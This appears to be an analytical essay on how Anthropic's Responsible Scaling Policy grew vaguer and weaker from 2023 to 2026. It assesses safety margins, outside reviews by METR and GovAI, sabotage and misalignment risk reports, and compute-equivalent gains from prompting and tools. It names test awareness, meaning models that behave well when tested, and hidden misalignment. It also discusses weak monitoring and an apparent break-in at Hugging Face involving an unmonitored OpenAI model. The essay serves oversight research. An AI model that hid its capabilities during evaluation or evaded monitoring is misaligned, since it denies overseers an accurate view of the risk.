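SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the October 2024 rewrite. It complained that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with descriptions of what the company hoped to detect and achieve. SaferAI saw this as asking outsiders to "trust us" instead of giving them metrics they could verify. It had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience, and it worried that the company could easily move a loosely worded threshold once a model came close to it.

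Its main example was the level 3 threshold for autonomy. In 2023, a model reached that threshold if it succeeded on half of a list of self-replication tasks. In 2024, a model had to be able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or speed up AI progress dramatically, which Anthropic put at roughly a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year.

SaferAI's example concerns where the danger begins, which is a separate question from how far below that point the tests should trigger. A company could define the danger in words and still keep a sixfold margin, or define it with a list of tasks and judge the margin without a fixed number. So the example is weak evidence about the elicitation buffer, even though Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same rewrite.

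The new definition also kept a number, a 1,000-fold increase in one year. The growth estimates Anthropic published with the rewrite put ordinary progress at about 35-fold a year, so 1,000-fold is about two years' progress in one (35 × 35 = 1,225). But a company's staff can only estimate its overall rate of progress, whereas a tester can count how many tasks a model passes.

SaferAI also picked the half of the 2023 definition that included a score. For the other half, which covered misuse, Anthropic wrote only that access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic was still developing the tests at that point. By version 2.1, it had specified the types of weapon and the people it was worried about (those with roughly an undergraduate science education).

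In version 3.4, Anthropic gives still more detail about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and asks whether a model could replace a specialist whose expertise perhaps a few hundred people in the world share. The harm has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic doesn't attach a test score to this description, but an expert could argue about whether a particular model fits it, which would have been hard with the phrase "substantially increase". The thresholds for misuse therefore became more specific over time.

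One reader who went through SaferAI's charges point by point came to a mixed conclusion that seems about right. He thought the threshold for AI research was much higher than before, the weapons threshold about the same, and the standard for safeguards on released models slightly weaker. He saw no weakening in security, because both versions were vague about it. He agreed that the new policy was vaguer overall, but doubted that the old one had been as precise as SaferAI remembered.

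### Where Anthropic plainly promised less

The autonomy example is better evidence that Anthropic weakened its policy than that it made the policy vague. Version 1.0 required level 3 safeguards for any model that reached the self-replication threshold. In the 2024 rewrite, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't itself require the safeguards. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities justified level 3.

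Anthropic lists other reductions in its log of changes. In version 1.0, it promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. A breach would have been obvious, because the tests would either be defined by then or not. In March 2025 the company dropped the promise, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

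Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that went with its level 3 safeguards, which it first activated that same month. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible.

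Some changes strengthened the commitments. The 2024 rule that a model counts as dangerous unless staff can show otherwise was stricter than anything in version 1.0. GovAI points out that version 3.0 kept every existing safeguard and weakened only the promises about future ones.

The reductions were visible because the old wording was clear enough for anyone to compare the old and new lists of excluded attackers. If Anthropic had originally promised only "appropriate" security, it could have stopped defending against insiders without changing the wording.

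### Had Anthropic ever fixed its tests in advance?

In a forum discussion of the 2024 rewrite, one critic argued that the commitments had become vaguer. Anthropic had originally tried to draw red lines, the critic wrote, even if it could later decide that a test it had failed was too cautious and that the line was safe to cross. Now staff would make up the tests as they went along, and two executives would make the decision, one of them a chief executive with an enormous incentive to release the model.

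Another reader replied that the old policy hadn't fully specified its tests either, and hadn't required anyone to design them before a training run. The reader added that executives would be ruling on a report in which staff had already argued that the model was below the threshold, so the chief executive could block a release that staff supported but couldn't force through one they opposed. The critic apologised for reading in a hurry and withdrew those parts of the complaint.

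The critic probably conceded too much. In its log, Anthropic describes the 2024 change as a move away from "prespecified evaluations", and the company had fixed at least a sample set of autonomy tasks and a pass mark, though nothing comparable for weapons. The executives' veto is also a weaker check than it looks if they could influence the case they were judging. In version 2.1, Anthropic gave them the "ultimate determination" of whether the case was good enough, and the people writing it worked for them.

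The critic still maintained that the trigger had changed. In 2023 a test result set off the response, at least on paper, whereas in 2024 the response depended on the outcome of an internal process that outsiders couldn't see. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been judging the risk without a fixed threshold all along, but was disappointed that the company had now made this official.

The critic also disliked some of the new wording. Saying that staff are "unable to make the required showing" is a mild way to describe a model that might be extremely dangerous. The promise to explain each test result may also have gone beyond what the science allows, since researchers often can't say why a model behaves as it does. If nobody can fully meet a requirement, staff have to decide how much explanation is enough, and readers of the policy can't tell what they will accept.

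The reader who defended the process found a different weakness in it. If Anthropic discovered that a model needed level 3 safeguards it didn't have, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance", and version 2.1 set no time limit on these measures. If a similar discovery amounted to an emergency under version 1.0, that version called for a detailed post-mortem and a policy change to prevent a recurrence.

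### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Nobody disputes that this weakened its commitments, and Karnofsky calls it the biggest change in version 3.0. People disagreed about whether the promise had ever been definite enough for the company to break.

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised in bold type to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reproduces an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

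Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. (Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, even if he later wanted to.) After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they wouldn't move. Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He argued that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea.

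Hubinger was talking about how specific the promise was and Habryka about how firmly it bound the company, so both could be right. But some people at Anthropic doubt that the early policy was specific. Drake Thomas, an employee who supports version 3.0, wrote that the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through". He thought none of them made clear what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change. He also accepted that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as more ironclad than made sense.

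Karnofsky answers that "revise anytime" poorly describes what happened, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year. He would like future changes to face some friction, but less than this one did. He also wants people to ask whether a change is good on its merits before they object that it loosens an earlier promise.

Nothing in the policy guarantees a year's delay before a rule changes, though such a delay would be useful because it can keep the rule in place for a generation of models. In version 3.4, changes need a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, approval by the board in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publication by the day they take effect. Anthropic's policy page lists four revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Most were small, though two altered the definition of the threshold for automated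 research.

The pause promise also had exceptions, which grew over time, according to a footnote by GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. From version 2 it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have had to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

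Version 3.0 reversed this exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The difference is greatest when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic then stays with the safeguards it started from, which are now the weaker ones. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its competitor-related promises apply.

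Mowshowitz concluded that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He gave Anthropic credit for admitting this before it had to break a promise. GovAI was hostile at first but became more positive, reasoning that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It thought the new reports and published goals made Anthropic's plans easier to assess, but complained that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

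GovAI also suggested promises that Anthropic could have made easily, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. Staff and directors could check these without relying on the science of evaluations. This helps answer the argument that specific commitments are impossible while that science is immature, because its immaturity only limits promises about what models can do.

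Vague wording may also attract less criticism. Thomas asked people to attack the new goals and risk reports in detail. He had three significant complaints and expected to see none of them on social media. Mowshowitz answered that statements that aren't commitments are hard to criticise productively. In his follow-up post, *Dive Into The Details*, he wrote that he would normally have paid closer attention to the exact text, but that the design principle of version 3.0 was flexibility. If careful readers stop reading the wording closely, the company will face less pressure to improve it.

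### What would count as a breach?

We can judge whether the commitments are testable by asking, for individual promises, what observation would show that Anthropic had broken them and who could make that observation.

| Version | Promise | What would show a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Test after every fourfold rise in effective compute | A model that grew more than fourfold without a test | Staff |
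| 1.0 | A sixfold buffer | A model that became dangerous less than sixfold above the warning | Nobody, without building a dangerous model |
| 1.0 | Respond if a model passes half the autonomy tasks | A pass that the company ignored | Staff, and perhaps outsiders once the model is on sale |
| 2.1 | Clear a model only if it is "unlikely" to reach a threshold | Cleared models that repeatedly cross with ordinary enhancements | Outsiders, after many cases |
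| 2.1 | Send the report to the board and the Trust before release | A release that came before the report | Directors and trustees |
| 3.4 | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | A gap of more than six months | Anyone |
| 3.4 | Publish an analysis when releasing a "significantly more capable" model | An internal finding with no published analysis | Staff |
| 3.4 | No contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns in public | Such a contract | Anyone who receives one |

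The fourfold rule was precise, but outsiders couldn't apply it. Suppose a company doubles its training compute and its algorithms become two and a half times as efficient. Effective compute has risen fivefold, so a test is due, but someone who knows only about the added compute would count a twofold rise and conclude that no test is needed yet. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to share test results "where possible" after a release. It did not promise to publish its models' effective compute, and its forecasts of their abilities were for internal use.

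The sixfold buffer was harder still to check, because the only direct way to find its true size was to keep training until the model was dangerous, which the buffer was meant to prevent. Anthropic also wrote that it had "aimed to set" the buffer at sixfold, so it arguably wouldn't have broken its promise if the buffer had turned out to be threefold.

The same difficulty affected rule 2a, which let Anthropic declare a triggered test "overly conservative", because nobody outside the company could check its estimate of the distance. If staff estimated eightfold when the truth was fourfold, they would have dismissed a warning they should have acted on. But the company had to publish a revised policy before it resumed training, so outsiders would have seen the revision and could have asked about it, even if they didn't know why it was made. Under version 2.1, staff who thought a test too cautious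 could explain this in the Capability Report without changing the policy.

The most testable substantive promise in version 1.0 concerned the autonomy tasks. Anthropic had described sample tasks and a pass mark, so a well-equipped outsider could have tried something similar on a model Anthropic was selling. If the model had failed, that would have proved little, since customers couldn't remove its safety training, but a pass would have been hard to dismiss. Under rule 2d, a pass could have forced the company to stop sales to new customers, or made its refusal to act visible. Outsiders had less than a year to try this before Anthropic replaced the tasks.

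Nothing in version 2.1 worked in quite that way, because a single bad outcome doesn't disprove the claim that something was unlikely. Suppose "unlikely" means a chance of at most one in ten, though Anthropic never gave a figure. If the company cleared 20 models and six later crossed a threshold, the probability of six or more doing so by chance would be about 1 per cent, and outsiders could fairly conclude that its judgment was poor. But Anthropic used this standard for only about sixteen months, which was too short to build such a record. It could also have called any technique that caused problems a "surprising" advance, since nobody had published a list of the advances that would count as unsurprising.

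Version 2.1 also contains smaller loopholes. Testing and the decision that followed "should ideally be concluded within about a month", and the words "ideally" and "about" make it hard to say that a company has missed the deadline. Since version 2.1, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties have included making judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. Somebody has to do this, but it means that an employee of the company decides whether the company has complied when the wording is ambiguous.

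In version 3.4, several important triggers depend on what Anthropic concludes rather than on the facts. For example, the company must publish an extra analysis of a new model only if "we determine" that the model is significantly more capable. If it never reaches that conclusion, it hasn't broken the rule, even if the conclusion was obvious. A test result alone therefore couldn't reveal a breach, though evidence of what the company concluded, such as a leaked memo, could.

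The procedural promises in version 3.4 are much easier to check. Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, so another has to appear by mid-February 2027, and anyone can see whether it does. Each report has to describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The ban on gagging contracts is even easier to check, because a single contract with such a clause would prove a breach, and the policy protects the right of whoever holds it to reveal that the clause exists.

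Employees can check some things that the public can't. Anthropic must give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 of them, who could notice if the public version left out something important. Until July 2026 the rule covered all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic narrowed it for reasons of secrecy, so fewer employees can now compare the two versions. Employees can also report violations anonymously. The board must be told promptly about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk, but Anthropic says only that it "may" notify the public.

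About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a thin report published on time would pass. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, defended version 3.0 by saying it offered far more verifiable transparency than before. He is right about the schedule and the paperwork. But in the old policy, Anthropic at least tried to specify what a model must not be able to do before the company had protected it. Version 3.4 contains far fewer commitments of this kind that anyone could catch Anthropic violating.

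Anthropic's most concrete targets are now in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. The company promises to grade itself openly against these goals and to keep old versions online, so outsiders can see whether it missed a goal or quietly made one easier. But it calls the goals "not hard commitments", so missing one would be embarrassing but would not be a breach.

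Chris Painter of METR saw another drawback to giving up fixed thresholds. He welcomed the new reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. When a model crosses a threshold set in advance, employees, journalists and governments have a specific occasion to ask what the company will do. Even honest reports may never create such an occasion if each describes only slightly more risk than the last.

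### What happens when the law enforces a company's own words

The wording matters more now that frameworks have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have and follow a safety framework, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. A company that breaks its own published rules may therefore also break the law.

This can give developers a reason to make their commitments vaguer. Under such a law, a three-day delay like Anthropic's would put a developer in breach of its framework if it had promised tests every three months, but probably not if it had promised to test "regularly".

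Vague wording gives a company only limited protection, because a regulator or a court would decide what "regularly" or "appropriate" means and may choose a stricter meaning than the company wants. Lawmakers can also impose duties that a developer can't escape by drafting its framework loosely. The quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that SB 53 mandates, which GovAI mentions, are one such duty.

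Anthropic has separated its voluntary promises from its legal ones. It publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, and in version 3.4 of the RSP it says it will address legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from the policy. The two documents also define catastrophic risk differently. A breach of the RSP is therefore not automatically a breach of the framework.

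This separation could make it safer for a company to be specific in its voluntary policy, because missing a target there needn't lead to a penalty. It could also mean that regulators enforce only the minimum commitments, while the ambitious ones stay in the voluntary policy. Karnofsky observes that much of the most promising regulation so far has asked companies to have a policy of roughly this type, and that no regulation close to passing has required specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. While that remains true, the strength of the law depends heavily on how much companies choose to write into their policies.

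## How the judgments have held up in practice

A company can make good or bad decisions whether its policy is vague or precise. Since May 2025, Anthropic has had to decide several times whether a model was safely below a threshold. It has published enough for outsiders to see some of the evidence it used and work out how large a margin it was really claiming.

### Claude Opus 4 and the level 3 safeguards

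When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its level 3 safeguards for the first time. It hadn't shown that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, but it could no longer show that it couldn't. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

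The most direct evidence came from a trial that Anthropic described in the Opus 4 system card. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant still made critical errors.

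Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was about 10 per cent below the 2.8 limit. A rule based only on this number would have cleared the model, but staff judged the result too close to the limit.

They were right not to rely on such a small gap. Anthropic gave both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. The uplift would be only 1.3 if the true scores were 38 per cent for the control group and 50 for the other group, but 6.3 if they were 12 and 76. Both averages are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions, but the trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one.

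Another fault of the upper line was that no model, however dangerous, could have crossed it in this trial. The control group scored 25 per cent and the maximum score was 100 per cent, so the largest possible uplift was fourfold. Anthropic also counted a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as dangerous. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because it would have required a score of 105 per cent.

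A multiplier like the old sixfold buffer would not have worked here either. An uplift of 1 means the model gives no help, so even a useless model would trigger an alarm set at 0.47, a sixth of 2.8. A twofold margin, with the alarm at 1.4, would still have flagged the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 1.53 and which Anthropic had cleared.

The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Line Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 |
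|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more is a significant risk | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 had been |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
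| General laboratory skills | Human level on all four tasks | Human level on three |

If one worrying test result had been enough to require the safeguards, Sonnet 3.7 would have needed them too, because it had already beaten the experts on the questions with images. Opus 4 would not have needed them under a rule that required worrying results on every test. Anthropic therefore had to decide which tests deserved the most weight. It discounted the image questions as too easy for current models and the knowledge questions as unreliably marked. Those reasons are sensible, but Anthropic gave them when it already knew the scores.

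Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 4 less cautiously than Opus 4, a larger model released at the same time. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the two long virology tasks, in the middle zone that called for further evaluation. Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold, mainly because its uplift in the planning trial was only 1.70 and Deloitte's experts found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the trial participants had used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the finished one. The company planned more analysis but didn't expect it to change the verdict.

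Anthropic had drawn out the models' abilities more thoroughly than in its first year. It gave them search tools and specialised software, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and let them make several attempts at the virology tasks. Even so, the finished models did better on the first virology task than the versions without safety training, which should worry anyone who relies on such versions to show a model's full ability.

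### A decision made before the results

The activation is weaker evidence of good judgment than it appears, because Anthropic had largely made the decision beforehand. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger safeguards even if it hadn't yet found them necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and to get practice running them.

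Anthropic had based its plan on a forecast, so staff did not have to argue in launch week over whether 2.53 was too close to 2.8. The decision worked partly because Anthropic made it early, which lends some support to the case for fixed margins. But Anthropic made it by judging the trend in its models, without using a formula.

Outsiders could see that the safeguards were on and could redo the trial's arithmetic, but Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results because publishing them might help an attacker. It gave its complete assessment to the outside experts who tested the model. Other developers offered less evidence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that summer and listed a trial for Anthropic but none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

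### The grey zone

When it announced the safeguards, Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. In February 2026, more than nine months later, the company still couldn't show that the risk was either high or low, despite more testing. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", and Anthropic calls it the "zone of ambiguity".

A safety margin can be measured from either end of the grey zone, which runs from the lowest level at which a model might be dangerous (L) to the level at which the evidence would convince most people that it is (H). On Anthropic's 2024 estimates, effective compute grows about 14-fold in nine months. Newer models were still in the zone after that time, so suppose that H is 14 times L. A sixfold margin measured down from H would put the alarm at about 2.3L, which is inside the zone, so it would go off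 only after the model might already have become dangerous.

If the developer measures down from L instead, the alarm goes off at a sixth of L. The developer then has to run stronger safeguards while effective compute grows 84-fold, which takes about fifteen months at the same pace, before anyone can prove that the safeguards were needed. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows where either end of the zone is, but they show that choosing the end matters more than choosing the multiplier. Staff who judge that a model is "sufficiently far" below a threshold also have to choose an end, perhaps without noticing.

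In 2025 Anthropic treated doubt about Claude's capabilities as a reason to act. It added filters, which are models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers about weapons. These needed only a moderate amount of extra computing, and Anthropic later said that it had met the whole level 3 standard at a reasonable cost. It thought the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, so the same caution at those levels could mean stopping work for as long as the doubt lasted.

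Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for its warnings to persuade governments. He fears that a company that stopped inside the grey zone would mostly look as though it were raising a false alarm. This is a reasonable worry about persuading other people, but it doesn't make a model in the zone any safer, and someone who cares mainly about avoiding a catastrophe could accept the false alarms.

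Acting early also helps only if the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company disclosed a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic revised its earlier view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still rated that risk as low. Outsiders who knew only that Anthropic had activated the safeguards would have overestimated the protection.

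### Ruling out automated research

Anthropic's staff didn't know what passing scores on biology tests meant for work in a laboratory. With the threshold for automated AI research, they could watch the model at work in their own company, but they were running out of tests that it failed.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and its framing could have affected the replies. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

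Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and a single answer matters in a small survey. If a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do their job and all 20 say no, the share of all its researchers who would say yes could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even a survey without errors would measure what staff believe about the model, and those beliefs could change soon afterwards if somebody found a better way to use it.

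METR's other objection, which bears more directly on the margin, was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research well before it could replace researchers. If the danger begins when the pace of research doubles, for example, evidence that the model has not replaced any researchers doesn't show how far away the danger is. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and other measures that would give earlier warning.

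METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the Risk Report alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the release, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response. METR took these into account in an updated version of *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

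So the verdict was probably right, but the published case for it was poor. A safety margin has to be adequate before a release, when the company doesn't yet have the months of uneventful use that can later show a model was harmless. If the verdict had been wrong, the company might have found out through harm the model caused.

By June, METR's own tests could no longer settle the question. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR did see the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR concluded from these weaknesses, the general trend and a little extra information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 probably couldn't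 fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Supporters of overall judgment recommend this kind of reasoning because it takes into account why a model fails, not just how often. It is also fragile, because better scaffolding might partly correct weaknesses like misreading instructions and choosing bad measures, for example by having a second model check the plan. METR didn't estimate how much such a correction would improve the model's performance.

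Anthropic's February judgment that it had not crossed the threshold held for nine months at most, until the company told investors in November that it had met the threshold. It may have held for only five, since METR thought the July models could already have crossed the early warning threshold. This doesn't prove the February judgment was wrong, because Anthropic trained more capable models in the meantime and changed the definition twice. But readers would have been wrong to infer from it that the threshold was a long way off.

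The changing definition makes the record hard to score. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify a threshold if a model crosses it and nothing bad happens. Sometimes they should, because a threshold that harmless models cross is badly placed. But a company that keeps moving its thresholds to match experience will never build a list of its mistakes, and without one nobody can tell how large its next margin should be.

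Better access for outsiders has helped less than one might hope. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic that autumn included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see where the gaps were. But METR reported that much of the secret evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all the evidence might therefore have shown readers the uncertainty without resolving it.

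### Pressure on the people who judge

Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities covered by the next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought the models had a reasonable chance of crossing within two years. He was also tempted to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

The public record is consistent with his view that the company made no unreasonable calls, but it can't confirm it. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions about risk but found that the company had argued badly for one of them. One would expect that result from honest staff in a hurry, or from staff who knew which answer was convenient and stopped looking once they had enough support for it. The miscounted survey answer made the model look safer, but one mistake is too few to show a bias. That would take many cases in which the errors consistently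 favored the convenient answer.

The consequences of each judgment may explain part of the pattern. Anthropic was cautious with Opus 4, when caution meant running extra filters. In February 2026 it replaced the policy under which crossing the higher thresholds could have led to a pause, and by November it was willing to announce that it had met the research threshold. Karnofsky had predicted that people would assess risk more honestly once the consequences were less severe. The sequence fits his view but doesn't prove it, because faster models would explain the November announcement just as well.

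### Agreement with a verdict, doubt about the method

Anthropic has also had to judge whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Its first attempt was a pilot report on sabotage risk, written in the summer of 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts the company's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this would hold for future models within a stated scope. That scope is a kind of margin, because it commits the company to saying which changes would leave its argument valid. METR saw confidential evidence, unavailable to ordinary readers, that Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below its next threshold for autonomy.

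METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It again gave weight to the weeks people had used the model without a major incident.

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". One of its claims was that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supported this with four arguments, each of which showed only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments were based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, the new models' own training, and direct tests of their behaviour.

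Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But if a model can recognise tests and behave well during them, both the direct tests and the reassuring experience with earlier models that passed similar tests lose much of their value. Anthropic listed test awareness among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. Either would undermine a margin based on gradual progress. Anthropic also published Claude's review of the assessment, which is not really an independent check on Claude.

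In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The reviewers gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models well behaved. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

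That last doubt limits how reassuring the agreement is. If a method would produce a verdict of "low" whether the risk was low or high, a correct verdict this time is no evidence that the method works. The doubt also means that the verdict, like every other allowance for missed capabilities, depends on whether the models can do more than the tests show. As the models improve, the main reason for calling the risk low gets weaker, and the verdict has to rest instead on safeguards, which METR wasn't ready to rely on for that purpose.

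The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, and the company could have vetoed or cut their review. It made no cuts, and they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to find out.

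### An underestimate at OpenAI

Like Anthropic, OpenAI treats doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards. This protects people only when staff realise they are unsure, and they did not realise it before the break-in at Hugging Face.

This is the clearest case so far of a wrong judgment about capability. The model went unmonitored because expectations of it were low, without any badly argued report or disputed threshold. This happened before release, so a safety margin applied at launch, whether numeric or based on judgment, would have come too late. An advantage of the monitoring rule OpenAI adopted in August is that it doesn't depend on anyone expecting trouble.

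## Converting gains from tools and prompting into training compute

A model can pass a capability threshold without more training if somebody finds better prompts or tools for it. A margin stated in compute allows for this only if such improvements can be converted into compute. In December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its sixfold margin, Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement.

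Suppose a developer's tests correctly place a model at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If somebody finds an enhancement with a gain of 5, the model will perform like one at five-sixths of the danger level. If the gain is 8, it will perform like one a third above that level. The margin therefore has to be larger than the gain, and larger still if it must also cover growth in training.

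### How the conversion works

To measure a gain, researchers first test several ordinary models from the same family, each trained with a different amount of compute, and draw a scaling curve, f, through the scores. An ordinary model trained with compute C scores f(C). Each model should have the best balance of size and training data for its compute, because a badly balanced model will make extra compute look less useful than it is.

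The researchers then add the enhancement to a model trained with compute C and record its new score, p. Reading the curve backwards from p gives f⁻¹(p), the compute an ordinary model would need to score as well. Dividing by the compute the model actually had gives the gain:

gain = f⁻¹(p) / C

In one of the paper's examples, a model writes many solutions to each difficult maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picks the one most likely to be right. Earlier verifiers learned only from whether each final answer was correct. A team at OpenAI instead trained one on people's marks for every step of the reasoning. With the older kind of verifier, a model solved 52 per cent of the problems, and a model with about 200 times as much pre-training compute solved 72 per cent. With the new verifier, the smaller model solved about 60 per cent.

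Now assume that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A model with x times the compute then scores

f(xC) = 52 + 20 × log(x) / log(200)

Setting this equal to 60 gives log(x) / log(200) = 8/20, so x = 200^0.4, or about 8. The new verifier was equivalent to roughly an eightfold increase in training compute.

That figure depends heavily on how much scores rise with training compute. If 200 times the compute had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to 69 times the compute (200^0.8). If it had added 40 points, the improvement would have been equivalent to about 3 times the compute (200^0.2). Enhancements therefore look more valuable on tests where extra training compute raises scores less.

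In most cases, Davidson and colleagues didn't have enough data to draw a curve, so they looked for a small model that, with an enhancement, beat a larger model without it. They then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. This gives a minimum, because the enhanced model might also have beaten an even larger model. All their figures come from results that other researchers had published for other purposes. They have little confidence in any single estimate, but they think the whole set is a fair guide to what a typical enhancement adds.

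### What the 2023 survey found

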